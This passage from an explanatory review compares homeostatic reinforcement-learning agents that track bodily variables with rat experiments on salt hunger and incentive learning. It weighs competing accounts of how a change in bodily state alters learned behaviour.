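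The effect of adding a hunger gauge to this agent would have depended on how Pae connected it. If the gauge had been an extra input and the decoder still predicted only the surroundings, the gauge would have improved few predictions. Training the policy could not have kept hunger information in the internal states, because Pae blocks the policy's errors from adjusting them. If the decoder had also had to predict the gauge, hunger would have stayed in the loss. But the policy would then have favoured predictable hunger over low hunger, because a gauge stuck at 10 is as easy to predict as one stuck at 0.

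Pae found that when the statistics of the environment switched back and forth, the slow state changed gradually and took a different course in each direction, while the randomness of the agent's choices differed little between directions. This makes the slow state a record of the past, but it doesn't show that the slow state affects what the agent does. Pae proposes to test that by altering the slow state and holding everything else fixed.

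### Reward as progress towards a set point

Reward-trained agents with bodies mostly follow *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014). Keramati and Gutkin wanted to connect theories of bodily regulation with reinforcement learning. Theories of bodily regulation explained what triggers a correction such as eating, but not how an animal learns the complicated behaviour needed to find food. Reinforcement learning could explain how the animal learns this behaviour, but it took the reward as given.

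Their answer is the homeostatic reward described earlier, computed from several bodily variables at once. If hᵢ is the value of the i-th variable and hᵢ* its set point, the drive in the body's state H is

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m),

and the reward is the fall in D. The numbers m and n determine how steeply the drive grows, and Keramati and Gutkin take n > m > 1. They note that the drive can also be read as surprise, which would make a set point the same kind of fixed expectation that active inference relies on.

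Take n = 4 and m = 2, and suppose an animal regulates hunger and thirst, each with a set point of 0. If it isn't thirsty, its drive is simply the square of its hunger. A meal that lowers hunger by 3 then has these effects:

| Before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hunger 7, thirst 0 | 49 | 16 | 33 |
| Hunger 3, thirst 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Hunger 0, thirst 0 | 0 | 9 | −9 |
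| Hunger 7, thirst 7 | 69.3 | 51.5 | 17.8 |

Under Keramati and Gutkin's formula, a meal is more rewarding to a hungrier animal and less rewarding to one that is also very thirsty. It is punishing to an animal already at its set point, because it pushes the animal past that point. Keramati and Gutkin chose this formula partly because deprivation and competing needs affect animals' behaviour.

Suppose the animal is at its fork, with food on the left and water on the right. Half the time its hunger is 7 and its thirst is 0, and the other half these values are swapped. The camera image is the same in both cases. The hungry animal gets a reward of 33 for turning left and −0.8 for turning right, and these rewards are swapped for the thirsty animal. A policy that uses hunger and thirst to choose gets 33 every time, while one that ignores them averages 16.1 whichever way it turns. Reinforcement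 learning strengthens whatever brings more reward, so here it strongly favors a policy that depends on the state of the body. Keramati and Gutkin accordingly have the learner use internal and external states together.

The advantage arises because the best turn depends on the body's state. If the fork offered only food and the animal were always somewhat hungry, turning left would be best at every gauge reading, and a policy that ignored the gauge would do just as well. The gauge would also be unnecessary if another input, such as a clock, showed which need was greater. Reward training, like prediction training, can leave a useless input unused. But in reward training, an input is useful only if it helps the agent choose an action, whether or not it helps predict an observation.

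Keramati and Gutkin also proved that collecting this reward amounts to keeping the body stable. Let Dₜ be the drive at step t and γ the discount on later rewards. Adding up the discounted rewards gives

Σ γᵗ (Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The starting drive D₀ is fixed, so the policy that earns the most reward is also the one that keeps later drives lowest. This holds only if rewards are discounted, because with γ = 1 the total depends only on where the body starts and ends. An animal with a hunger of 7 would then earn 49 whether it ate its fill at once or went hungry for ten more steps first. With γ = 0.9, the delayed meal is worth only about 17.

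An agent that learns this way can act before anything is wrong with its body. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 500 agents that saw a cue an hour before a dose of ethanol lowered their temperature. At the cue, each agent could start warming itself or do nothing. The agents learned to warm themselves because this reduced the later fall in temperature, and earlier experiments had found the same pattern in animals. An agent's temperature is still normal when it makes this choice, so it has to rely on the cue instead. Its body affects the choice only through the reward that follows.

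This kind of reward also differs from the curiosity bonuses that researchers use to make agents explore. The *Interoceptive machine framework* points out that a reward based on the body's needs still constrains behaviour when the agent's surroundings contain nothing new.

### A simulated animal that balances its diet

Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, applied the method to an agent that has to learn to walk as well as eat. The agent has four legs and eight motorized joints, and its walled arena contains ten red and ten blue food balls. A neural network sets the force at each joint 20 times a second. Of the network's 69 inputs, 27 describe the body's posture and movement, 40 give the distance to food in each direction, and 2 give the levels of a red and a blue nutrient.

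In the basic version, both nutrients fall slowly, and eating a ball raises the nutrient of its colour by 0.1, enough for about 33 seconds. The set point for each nutrient is 0, and the animal dies if either level rises above 1 or falls below −1. The reward is 100 times the fall in the squared distance from the set point, minus small penalties for leaning over and using force. For example, if red is at −0.3 and blue at 0, eating a red ball gives a reward of 100 × (0.09 − 0.04) = 5, while eating a blue ball gives −1. If red is at 0 and blue at −0.3, the rewards are swapped. The nutrient levels determine which food is worth walking to, though only two of the 69 inputs measure them directly.

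Yoshida and colleagues wanted to know whether such an agent eats like a real animal over the long run. Biologists study this by giving animals a single food with the wrong balance of nutrients, so that they have to eat too much of one or too little of the other. Suppose an animal would ideally eat 10 units of each nutrient, but its only food contains two units of red for every unit of blue. Different species compromise in different ways:

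| Rule | Red eaten | Blue eaten |
|---|---:|---:|
| Closest distance: get as near as possible to the ideal diet | 12 | 6 |
| Equal distance: make the excess equal the shortage | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| No interaction: regulate blue and disregard red | 20 | 10 |

The researchers kept the reward the same and reproduced all three patterns by changing only the agent's metabolism. When the two nutrients rose and fell separately, the agent followed the closest-distance rule, as expected from a reward based on squared distance. When the body could convert a surplus of one nutrient to cover a shortage of the other, the agent followed the equal-distance rule. When the body immediately discarded any red it took in, the agent regulated only blue. Changing how heavily each nutrient counted also shifted the long-run diet predictably.

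The researchers froze the network's weights before these tests, so the agent could not adjust its diet by learning. Its policy must have been responding to information about its body, and the two nutrient inputs are by far the most direct source. Holding those inputs fixed would test more directly how much the policy relies on them. The experiments were also run entirely in simulation, with imaginary nutrients.

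A network trained to predict the other 67 inputs from the same recordings would have relied much less on the nutrient levels, because they would add little information about the legs' next positions beyond what the joint forces provide. The nutrient levels would be more useful if hunger made the body weaker. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* calls a body vulnerable when its internal state affects the agent's ability to look after it. If a starving animal takes shorter steps, its hunger helps predict the next camera image, so even a network trained only to predict would benefit from tracking nutrient levels, though it would need something else to make it eat.

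### Agents that recorded their energy but hardly used it

Hayes (2026), in *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability*, examined what happens inside agents that have to manage an energy supply. ("Allostatic" regulation prepares for needs before they arise.) The agents have 40 steps to find and eat three items of food on a 7-by-7 grid while avoiding three threats. They receive only seven inputs: two numbers each for the noisy directions to the nearest food and the nearest threat, and one each for their energy, the time elapsed, and whether they are standing on food. Eating restores energy, and the episode ends if energy runs out.

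One type of agent uses an ordinary recurrent network. The others use spiking networks, whose units build up charge and send brief pulses, as neurons do. All the agents also receive a "trace", a record of recent observations that fades according to a rule Hayes designed.

In Hayes's study, some of the spiking agents learned by *behaviour cloning*, which means imitating recorded actions, and others by reinforcement learning. Hayes does not specify the algorithm or loss for either, or say which method trained the recurrent agent. The word "predictive" in the title refers to what probes could predict from the agents' internal activity after training, and Hayes does not describe the training itself as prediction. The study therefore shows what agents trained to act did with an energy signal, but it can't show what a prediction loss does to one.

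Hayes trained some probes to predict from the early part of an episode whether the agent would eat all the food safely and efficiently, and others to detect whether its energy was currently low. The scores below are ROC-AUC values. In the first column, this is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| What the probe reads | Later success | Low energy |
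|---|---:|---:|
| All internal features | 0.768 | 0.957 |
| Internal dynamics | 0.760 | 0.952 |
| Internal dynamics without energy terms | 0.755 | 0.927 |
| Observations | 0.757 | 1.000 |
| Observations without energy | 0.691 | 0.663 |
| Trace alone | 0.841 | 0.798 |

The agents' internal activity predicted success hardly any better than their observations did (0.768 against 0.757). Hayes's hand-built trace was the best predictor. Two probes can reach similar scores using different information, so internal activity may still add something to the observations. Testing this would require a probe that reads both together. But the scores give little support to the idea that training produced a much richer forecast than the inputs already contained.

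Removing the energy reading from the observations lowered the success score by 0.066, while removing the explicit energy terms from the internal dynamics lowered it by only 0.005. Information about energy had spread through the network, since a probe could still detect low energy from the remaining internal activity with a score of 0.927, far above the 0.663 it could get from the other observations.

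Yet the trained agents barely needed the energy input. When Hayes replaced it with a neutral value, their average success rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. Setting the contact input to zero, so that an agent could no longer sense that it was standing on food, lowered the rate by 37.3 points, and removing the trace lowered it by 31.3.

These averages cover several agents and environments, so gains in some could have hidden losses in others. An agent might also change its route without changing its chance of success. In the spiking networks, energy could also act through a built-in mechanism that adjusts how readily their units respond. Disabling that mechanism lowered success by 3.8 points, a small effect but larger than that of the neutral input. Even so, these agents come close to ignoring a signal they still have, and Hayes reports no prediction loss in them that could be responsible.

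The task probably explains this. An agent standing on food should eat it whether its energy is high or low, and it should avoid threats either way. Energy determines how long the agent can continue, but it rarely changes the best next move. But in Yoshida and colleagues' arena, the nutrient levels determine whether a red ball is worth 5 or −1. Hayes could make energy matter in the same way by placing some food beside a threat, so that only an agent about to run out of energy should risk taking it.

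## Rats tested in a bodily state new to them

The simulated agents that Yoshida and Hayes trained went through many different energy levels, so they could learn what each level meant for them. A rat that has never been short of salt has had no such chance. The internal signal of its salt level has always been about the same, so the signal has not helped it predict anything, and the rat cannot have learned from experience what a different level means. Two sets of experiments have put rats in this position. In one, the rats changed their behaviour at once, and in the other they behaved as if their bodies had not changed.

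### A lever that announced very salty water

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 female rats. From time to time a metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and a tube in the rat's mouth then delivered a squirt of 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. The tube was needed because rats usually won't drink anything so salty. A second lever, on the opposite wall and with a different sound, was followed by a squirt of sugar-water, and a third by nothing. Nothing the rat did, including pressing a lever, affected the squirts.

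After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes stayed pressed against the opposite wall while it was out.

The researchers then injected two drugs, deoxycorticosterone and furosemide, which produce the brain signals of a severe salt shortage. The next day they presented the levers without any squirts. They counted each rat's approaches, sniffs and nibbles from video and subtracted its avoidance. The salt lever attracted the rats the first time it appeared, and within a few seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any previous day. That percentage is so large partly because they had been avoiding the lever, but the reversal is clear.

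The other two levers served as controls. The rats were as keen on the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third, so the injections had not just made them more active or more attracted to levers in general. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that practice with the sugar lever may have made it easier for a rat to find any lever attractive.

Although no rat had yet tasted strong salt in its new state, over 80% of them licked their paws or stuck out their tongues while the salt lever was out, as rats do when something tastes good. When the squirts of salt resumed later that day, the rats showed these signs of pleasure in response to the salt itself 40 times as often as on any earlier day. Tasting the salt did not make the lever more attractive.

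Five days after the test, when the rats' salt levels were back to normal, the lever attracted them much less. The last strong salt they had tasted had been pleasant, so rats relying on their latest experience should have kept approaching the lever.

In another 21 rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that neurons produce after being active. Salt hunger together with the salt lever raised Fos to 1,700% above its normal level in part of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. Salt hunger alone raised it much less. The groups were small. The paper's summary lists the orbitofrontal cortex among its regions, but the rise there was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

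### A lever that delivered sugar-water

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine described the contrasting result in a 2002 review. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar-water and to pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. Only the sugar-water could relieve their thirst, yet the rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain.

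Other rats had earlier been given pellets and sugar-water in sessions with no lever or chain. Those that had been hungry in these sessions later behaved like the first group, while those that had been thirsty pressed the sugar-water lever much more than they pulled the chain. Dickinson and Balleine call this *incentive learning*, meaning that an animal has to consume something in a given bodily state before it will work harder for it in that state.

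The same holds for hunger, according to *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*. Rats that learned to press a lever for food while hungry do not immediately press less when full, and rats that learned while full do not immediately press more when hungry. Both adjust only after eating the food in the new state.

Balleine's 1992 study unintentionally compared two actions, because to get food a rat had to press a lever, then walk to the food tray and push open a flap. Rats that had trained hungry and were now full pressed the lever frequently but did not go on to open the flap. Rats that had trained full and were now hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. The rats' current hunger controlled how often they opened the flap but not how often they pressed the lever, even though none of them had eaten this food in the new state.

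The smell of food at the flap might explain that difference. But a 1995 study by the same group examined the sequence more systematically and found that tasting the food in the new state had a slight effect on actions just before the food and a larger effect on earlier ones.

Thirsty rats do sometimes favour the sugar-water lever straight away. Shipley and Colwill reported this in 1996, and Dickinson and Balleine obtained the same result when they too used a weaker sugar solution. They suggested that weak sugar-water tastes much like plain water, which every laboratory rat has drunk when thirsty. If so, these rats had completed their incentive learning before the experiment began.

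### Byrnes's two routes

Byrnes has tried to explain both results with a single scheme. In it, the part of the brain that learns includes the cortex, the striatum and the amygdala. The cortex learns a model of the world and produces thoughts, such as the idea of walking to the lever. The Thought Assessors, the circuits described earlier that each learn to predict one innate signal, make forecasts from each thought. One large assessor forecasts *valence*, which Byrnes uses to mean the signal that determines whether the animal goes ahead with a thought. Hundreds of small ones forecast bodily events, such as nausea or a taste of salt.

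The steering part (the hypothalamus and brainstem) receives these forecasts along with signals about the state of the body, and its mostly innate circuits then set the actual valence. No voluntary action goes ahead without positive valence, so the learning part can't bypass the steering part in the way Demski expected the rest of a predictive network to bypass a fixed part.

In this scheme, a change in the body can alter behaviour in two ways. The first is through the learned forecast of valence. Thirst is one of the inputs to that forecast, so the assessor can learn that drinking sugar-water while thirsty leads to high valence, but only from occasions when the rat has done so. Afterwards, when the rat is thirsty and thinks of pressing the lever and getting sugar-water, the forecast will be high and the rat will press.

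The second route needs no such experience. The assessors make the same forecast, that salt is about to arrive, whether or not the rat is short of salt. An innate circuit then gives the expected salt a negative valence in a normal body and a positive one in a depleted body. Salt shortage can kill, so it is plausible that rats evolved this rule instead of each having to learn it.

The experimenters had blocked the first route in both experiments, since nothing in the rats' training made the new state informative. The second route was open in the salt experiment. The lever stayed out for eight seconds and the squirt came as it withdrew, so the lever produced a strong forecast of salt. In the sugar-water experiment, the rats pressed the lever several steps and some seconds before drinking. Byrnes proposes that forecasts of bodily events fade very quickly with delay and distraction, while the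 forecast of valence extends much further ahead. If so, a rat at the sugar-water lever would produce almost no forecast of drinking for its innate circuits to respond to.

A toy calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the total valence of a thought is

v + s × p,

where v is the learned forecast of valence, p is the strength of the forecast that a certain taste is about to arrive, and s is the innate worth of that taste in the present bodily state. The numbers are invented, and v is the value learned before the change of state.

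| Situation | v | p | s | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Salt lever, normal body | −1 | 0.9 | −2 | −2.8 |
| Salt lever, short of salt | −1 | 0.9 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Food lever, hungry | 1 | 0.05 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Food lever, full | 1 | 0.05 | −2 | 0.9 |
| Food flap, hungry | 1 | 0.9 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Food flap, full | 1 | 0.9 | −2 | −0.8 |

The change of state reverses the total at the salt lever and at the flap but barely changes it at the food lever. The full rat will stop pressing only if v itself falls, which requires the rat to eat a meal while full. The calculation also requires the innate response to the salt lever to be strong enough to outweigh the rats' learned dislike of it.

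An experience of Dickinson's own fits the scheme. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he saw the fruit at the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. The idea of watermelon was still appealing enough to send him looking for it, because the prediction of nausea arose only when the fruit was in front of him.

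### Salt hunger and an action that once produced salt

The two main experiments differ in timing, but also in that one used salt and the other sugar-water. Rats may have an innate rule for salt that they lack for sweet drinks. An experiment published by Dickinson and Nicholas in 1983 helps here because it combined salt hunger with a lever the rats had to press.

The rats could get both salty and plain water in their cage. One group had to press a lever to get the salty water and could get plain water from time to time without pressing. For the other group, the two were swapped. The experimenters then made all the rats short of salt and disconnected the lever. Salt hunger increased pressing, and more so in rats that had encountered more salt in the cage, although none had tasted salt while short of it. But the rats whose presses had produced salty water pressed no more often than those whose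 presses had produced plain water, so the increase does not clearly contradict the idea that a lever press comes too early for the innate circuits to influence it.

Byrnes's explanation is that the cage itself predicted salt with no delay, so being there made salt-hungry rats eager to do something, and the lever was the obvious thing to use. These rats had the same drive as those in Robinson and Berridge's experiment, but it did not lead them to choose the action that had produced the salt. This is evidence against the idea that the taste alone explains the difference between the two main results, but it does not show whether the delay or the need to act was decisive.

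The salt rats may have used the first route after all, which would be more awkward for Byrnes. They had never been severely short of salt, but they may have been slightly short at times, and their ordinary food may have tasted slightly salty. The learned forecast of valence could have generalized from those occasions, much as experience with plain water seems to have carried over to weak sugar-water. Byrnes thinks this is less likely than an innate rule but doesn't rule it out.

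### Hunger signals in the cortex

The first route works only if signals about the body reach the learning part. Incentive learning suggests that they do, but the basic result could also occur if rats that drank sugar-water while thirsty came to value it more in every state, without using thirst as an input.

Recordings from the insular cortex, which receives signals from the internal organs, provide more direct evidence. In a 2017 study, Livneh and colleagues imaged individual neurons there while mice looked at visual cues, one of which meant food. In hungry mice, the neurons responded more to the food cue than to the others, and this difference disappeared once the mice were full. When the researchers artificially switched on hunger neurons in the hypothalamus of full mice, the response pattern seen in hungry mice returned.

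A 2020 study in mice reported that background activity in the insular cortex between cues followed the body's gradual return from hunger or thirst to normal. Artificially induced hunger made full mice seek food again, but their background activity still matched that of a full mouse. The insular cortex seems to receive information about at least two things, the body's actual condition and what the hypothalamus is currently driving the animal to seek.

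If rats are similar, the thirsty rats at the sugar-water lever probably had a thirst signal in the cortex. In the terms used for artificial networks, they ignored rather than lost the signal when choosing between lever and chain, because they had never had a chance to learn how thirst related to sugar-water. The recordings do not prove this, since activity can vary with hunger without influencing a particular choice.

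### Remembering a taste or remembering its value

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, start from a distinction between two kinds of learning. A *model-free* learner stores only a value for each situation. If r is the reward it receives now and V(s′) its estimate for the next situation, it moves V(s), its estimate for the present one, by a fraction of

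r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where γ discounts later rewards. After many nasty squirts, V for the salt lever might be −4. Nothing in that number indicates that the squirts were salty, so a model-free rat would have kept avoiding the lever until it had tasted salt in its new state. The homeostatic reward of the simulated agents would likewise have come too late, because the drive falls only after the animal has taken in some salt.

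A *model-based* learner stores which events follow which, and works out their value when it needs to. In the simplest case the value of the lever is

V(lever, m) = γ × Σ P(taste | lever) × r(taste, m),

where m is the state of the body and the sum is over the possible tastes. If salt always follows the lever, γ is 1, and salt is worth −4 to a normal body and 4 to a depleted one, the lever's value goes from −4 to 4 as soon as m changes. The sugar lever keeps its value because salt hunger doesn't alter the worth of sugar. Dayan and Berridge conclude that the rats had learned the identity of the coming taste as well as its unpleasantness.

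This doesn't explain where r(salt, depleted) comes from, since the rats' only memories of intense salt were unpleasant. Dayan and Berridge suspect it comes from built-in machinery below the cortex. They cite a 1982 study by Wirsig and Grill, in which rats without a neocortex still changed how they responded to something they had learned about salt when they became short of it. Dayan and Berridge concede that nobody has yet worked out a full algorithm.

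Their account of the salt experiment is nearly the same as Byrnes's. Both require a learned prediction of a particular taste and an unlearned process that sets the taste's current value. Byrnes objects to calling this "model-based" because the term also covers planning with a learned model in the cortex, which he considers a completely different mechanism. That disagreement is partly about terminology. The accounts differ more over why lever pressing fails to adjust.

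One explanation Dayan and Berridge discuss is that *Pavlovian* responses, which a cue triggers whether or not they achieve anything, and *instrumental* actions, which an animal performs for their results, depend on different systems. The instrumental system may use a memory of how enjoyable an outcome was to value it, so it needs a new memory for each new state. *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* similarly treats incentive learning as a way to give a goal-directed system information about an outcome's actual value to the body.

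Daw, Niv and Dayan suggested in 2005 that the instrumental system might estimate the new value, but with some uncertainty because the state is unfamiliar. If the brain follows whichever system's estimate is more certain, an old habit will control behavior until the animal tastes the outcome and the uncertainty falls. Dayan and Berridge add that a Pavlovian prediction could be less uncertain, since it doesn't have to include an estimate of whether the action works.

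Dayan and Berridge suggest that long training makes a rat's expectation of the outcome less specific, which they call *defocusing*. A rat that has pressed a lever for sugar-water hundreds of times might expect only "something tasty", and thirst would not change how much that is worth to it. This could explain why extensive training sometimes makes behaviour resistant to changes in an outcome's value. It fits less well with the finding that a full rat keeps pressing the lever but leaves the flap alone, unless the expectation becomes specific again as the food gets closer.

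### Adjusting stored values by need

Other models keep stored values but adjust them for the body's present state. In *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) proposed a factor κ that represents the present state of the brain and body. In the version that Robinson and Berridge apply to salt, the reward learned for the cue changes from r to r + ln κ. If r is −2 and κ is 1, as in the training state, the value stays at −2. If salt hunger raises κ to 100, the value becomes about 2.6. Multiplying r by κ could not make the value positive, because r is negative and κ is positive.

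Dayan and Berridge, one of whom helped develop the model, acknowledge that it describes the change without explaining it. The brain has to apply the large κ to the salt lever and not the sugar lever, so it must already have information about which taste each lever predicts. A stored value alone doesn't contain that information.

*Reward Bases* answers this objection with a model that stores a separate value for each type of reward and weights each value by the animal's present need. Suppose a cue has a stored value of 3 for food and 1 for water. With weights of 1 for food and 0 for water, its total value is 3, and with the weights swapped it is 1. The model was designed partly to explain why dopamine neurons respond less to a cue for a devalued reward on the first trial after devaluation, which an ordinary stored value cannot explain. For the salt rats, the weight on salt would have to change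 from negative to positive in a state they had never experienced, so that change would have to be innate.

The sugar-water lever result is hard to explain with this model. If values for each type of reward spread back from the drink to the lever press as readily as ordinary values do, thirst should have made the rats favour the lever at once. The result makes sense if the hungry rats had stored sugar-water only as food, or if the separate values fade quickly with distance from the reward. The second explanation is essentially Byrnes's proposal.

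Changes in dopamine when an animal is full are not decisive either. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) found in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* that feeding rats until they were full quickly reduced the dopamine response to a food cue, without any new pairing of cue and food. This rules out a single stored value that only new pairings can change. But every rat has been full before, and as Dayan and Berridge point out, an animal near the end of a big meal has already experienced food as less attractive. The rats could have learned from earlier meals that food is less attractive when they are full, which is Byrnes's first route.

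### Experiments that would separate the accounts

The simplest test would withdraw the salt lever five or ten seconds before the salt arrives. Byrnes's account implies that salt-hungry rats would then find the lever much less attractive, even if they had learned to avoid it in their normal state. Rats with a full model of which events follow which should still be drawn to it despite the gap. Dayan and Berridge ask whether the mechanism works only when the taste follows immediately, or also across delays and intermediate events.

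Varying the amount of training would test the explanations based on habit and blurring. After only a few sessions, habits are weak and the expected outcome should still be distinct, so a thirsty rat should favour the sugar-water lever even if it has never drunk sugar-water while thirsty. If Byrnes is right, light training won't help, because the drink is just as far from the lever press.

Researchers could test whether the salt rats had generalized from mild shortages by raising one group on a diet so rich in salt that they were never even slightly short of it. Another group could go through occasional mild shortages and eat salty food during them. The reversal should be weaker or absent in the first group if generalization explains it, whereas an innate rule would produce it in both groups.

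Brain recordings could distinguish the two routes more directly. On the second route, neurons that forecast salt should respond to the lever in the same way before and after the injections, while valence changes further along, in the hypothalamus or brainstem. On the first route, the learned forecast of valence should already differ after the injections. An earlier study that Dayan and Berridge describe comes close to this test. It used a sound as the salt cue, so the rats had no object to approach. Neurons in the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the nucleus accumbens, fired more only when the sound and salt hunger occurred together. This shows the combined effect of the forecast and the bodily state, but not where in the brain the two first combine.

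Dayan and Berridge suspect that dopamine helps produce the instant reversal. They propose interfering with the prefrontal cortex's inputs to the midbrain's dopamine neurons to see whether the reversal survives. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* gives mixed support. Dopamine neurons responded differently to salt when animals were short of it, but blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens left salt appetite unchanged. The blocking result concerns the appetite for salt itself, so dopamine may still be necessary for a learned cue to become suddenly attractive.

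The cortex may matter more for incentive learning than for revaluing salt. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* attributes the updating of value in mice to the orbitofrontal cortex, whereas Wirsig and Grill's rats could revalue salt without a neocortex. The studies used different species and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. A fairer test would be to disable the orbitofrontal cortex in one group of rats and give them both tasks. If the two routes are separate, those rats should still run to the salt lever the first time they are short of salt, but drinking sugar-water while thirsty should no longer teach them to press for it.
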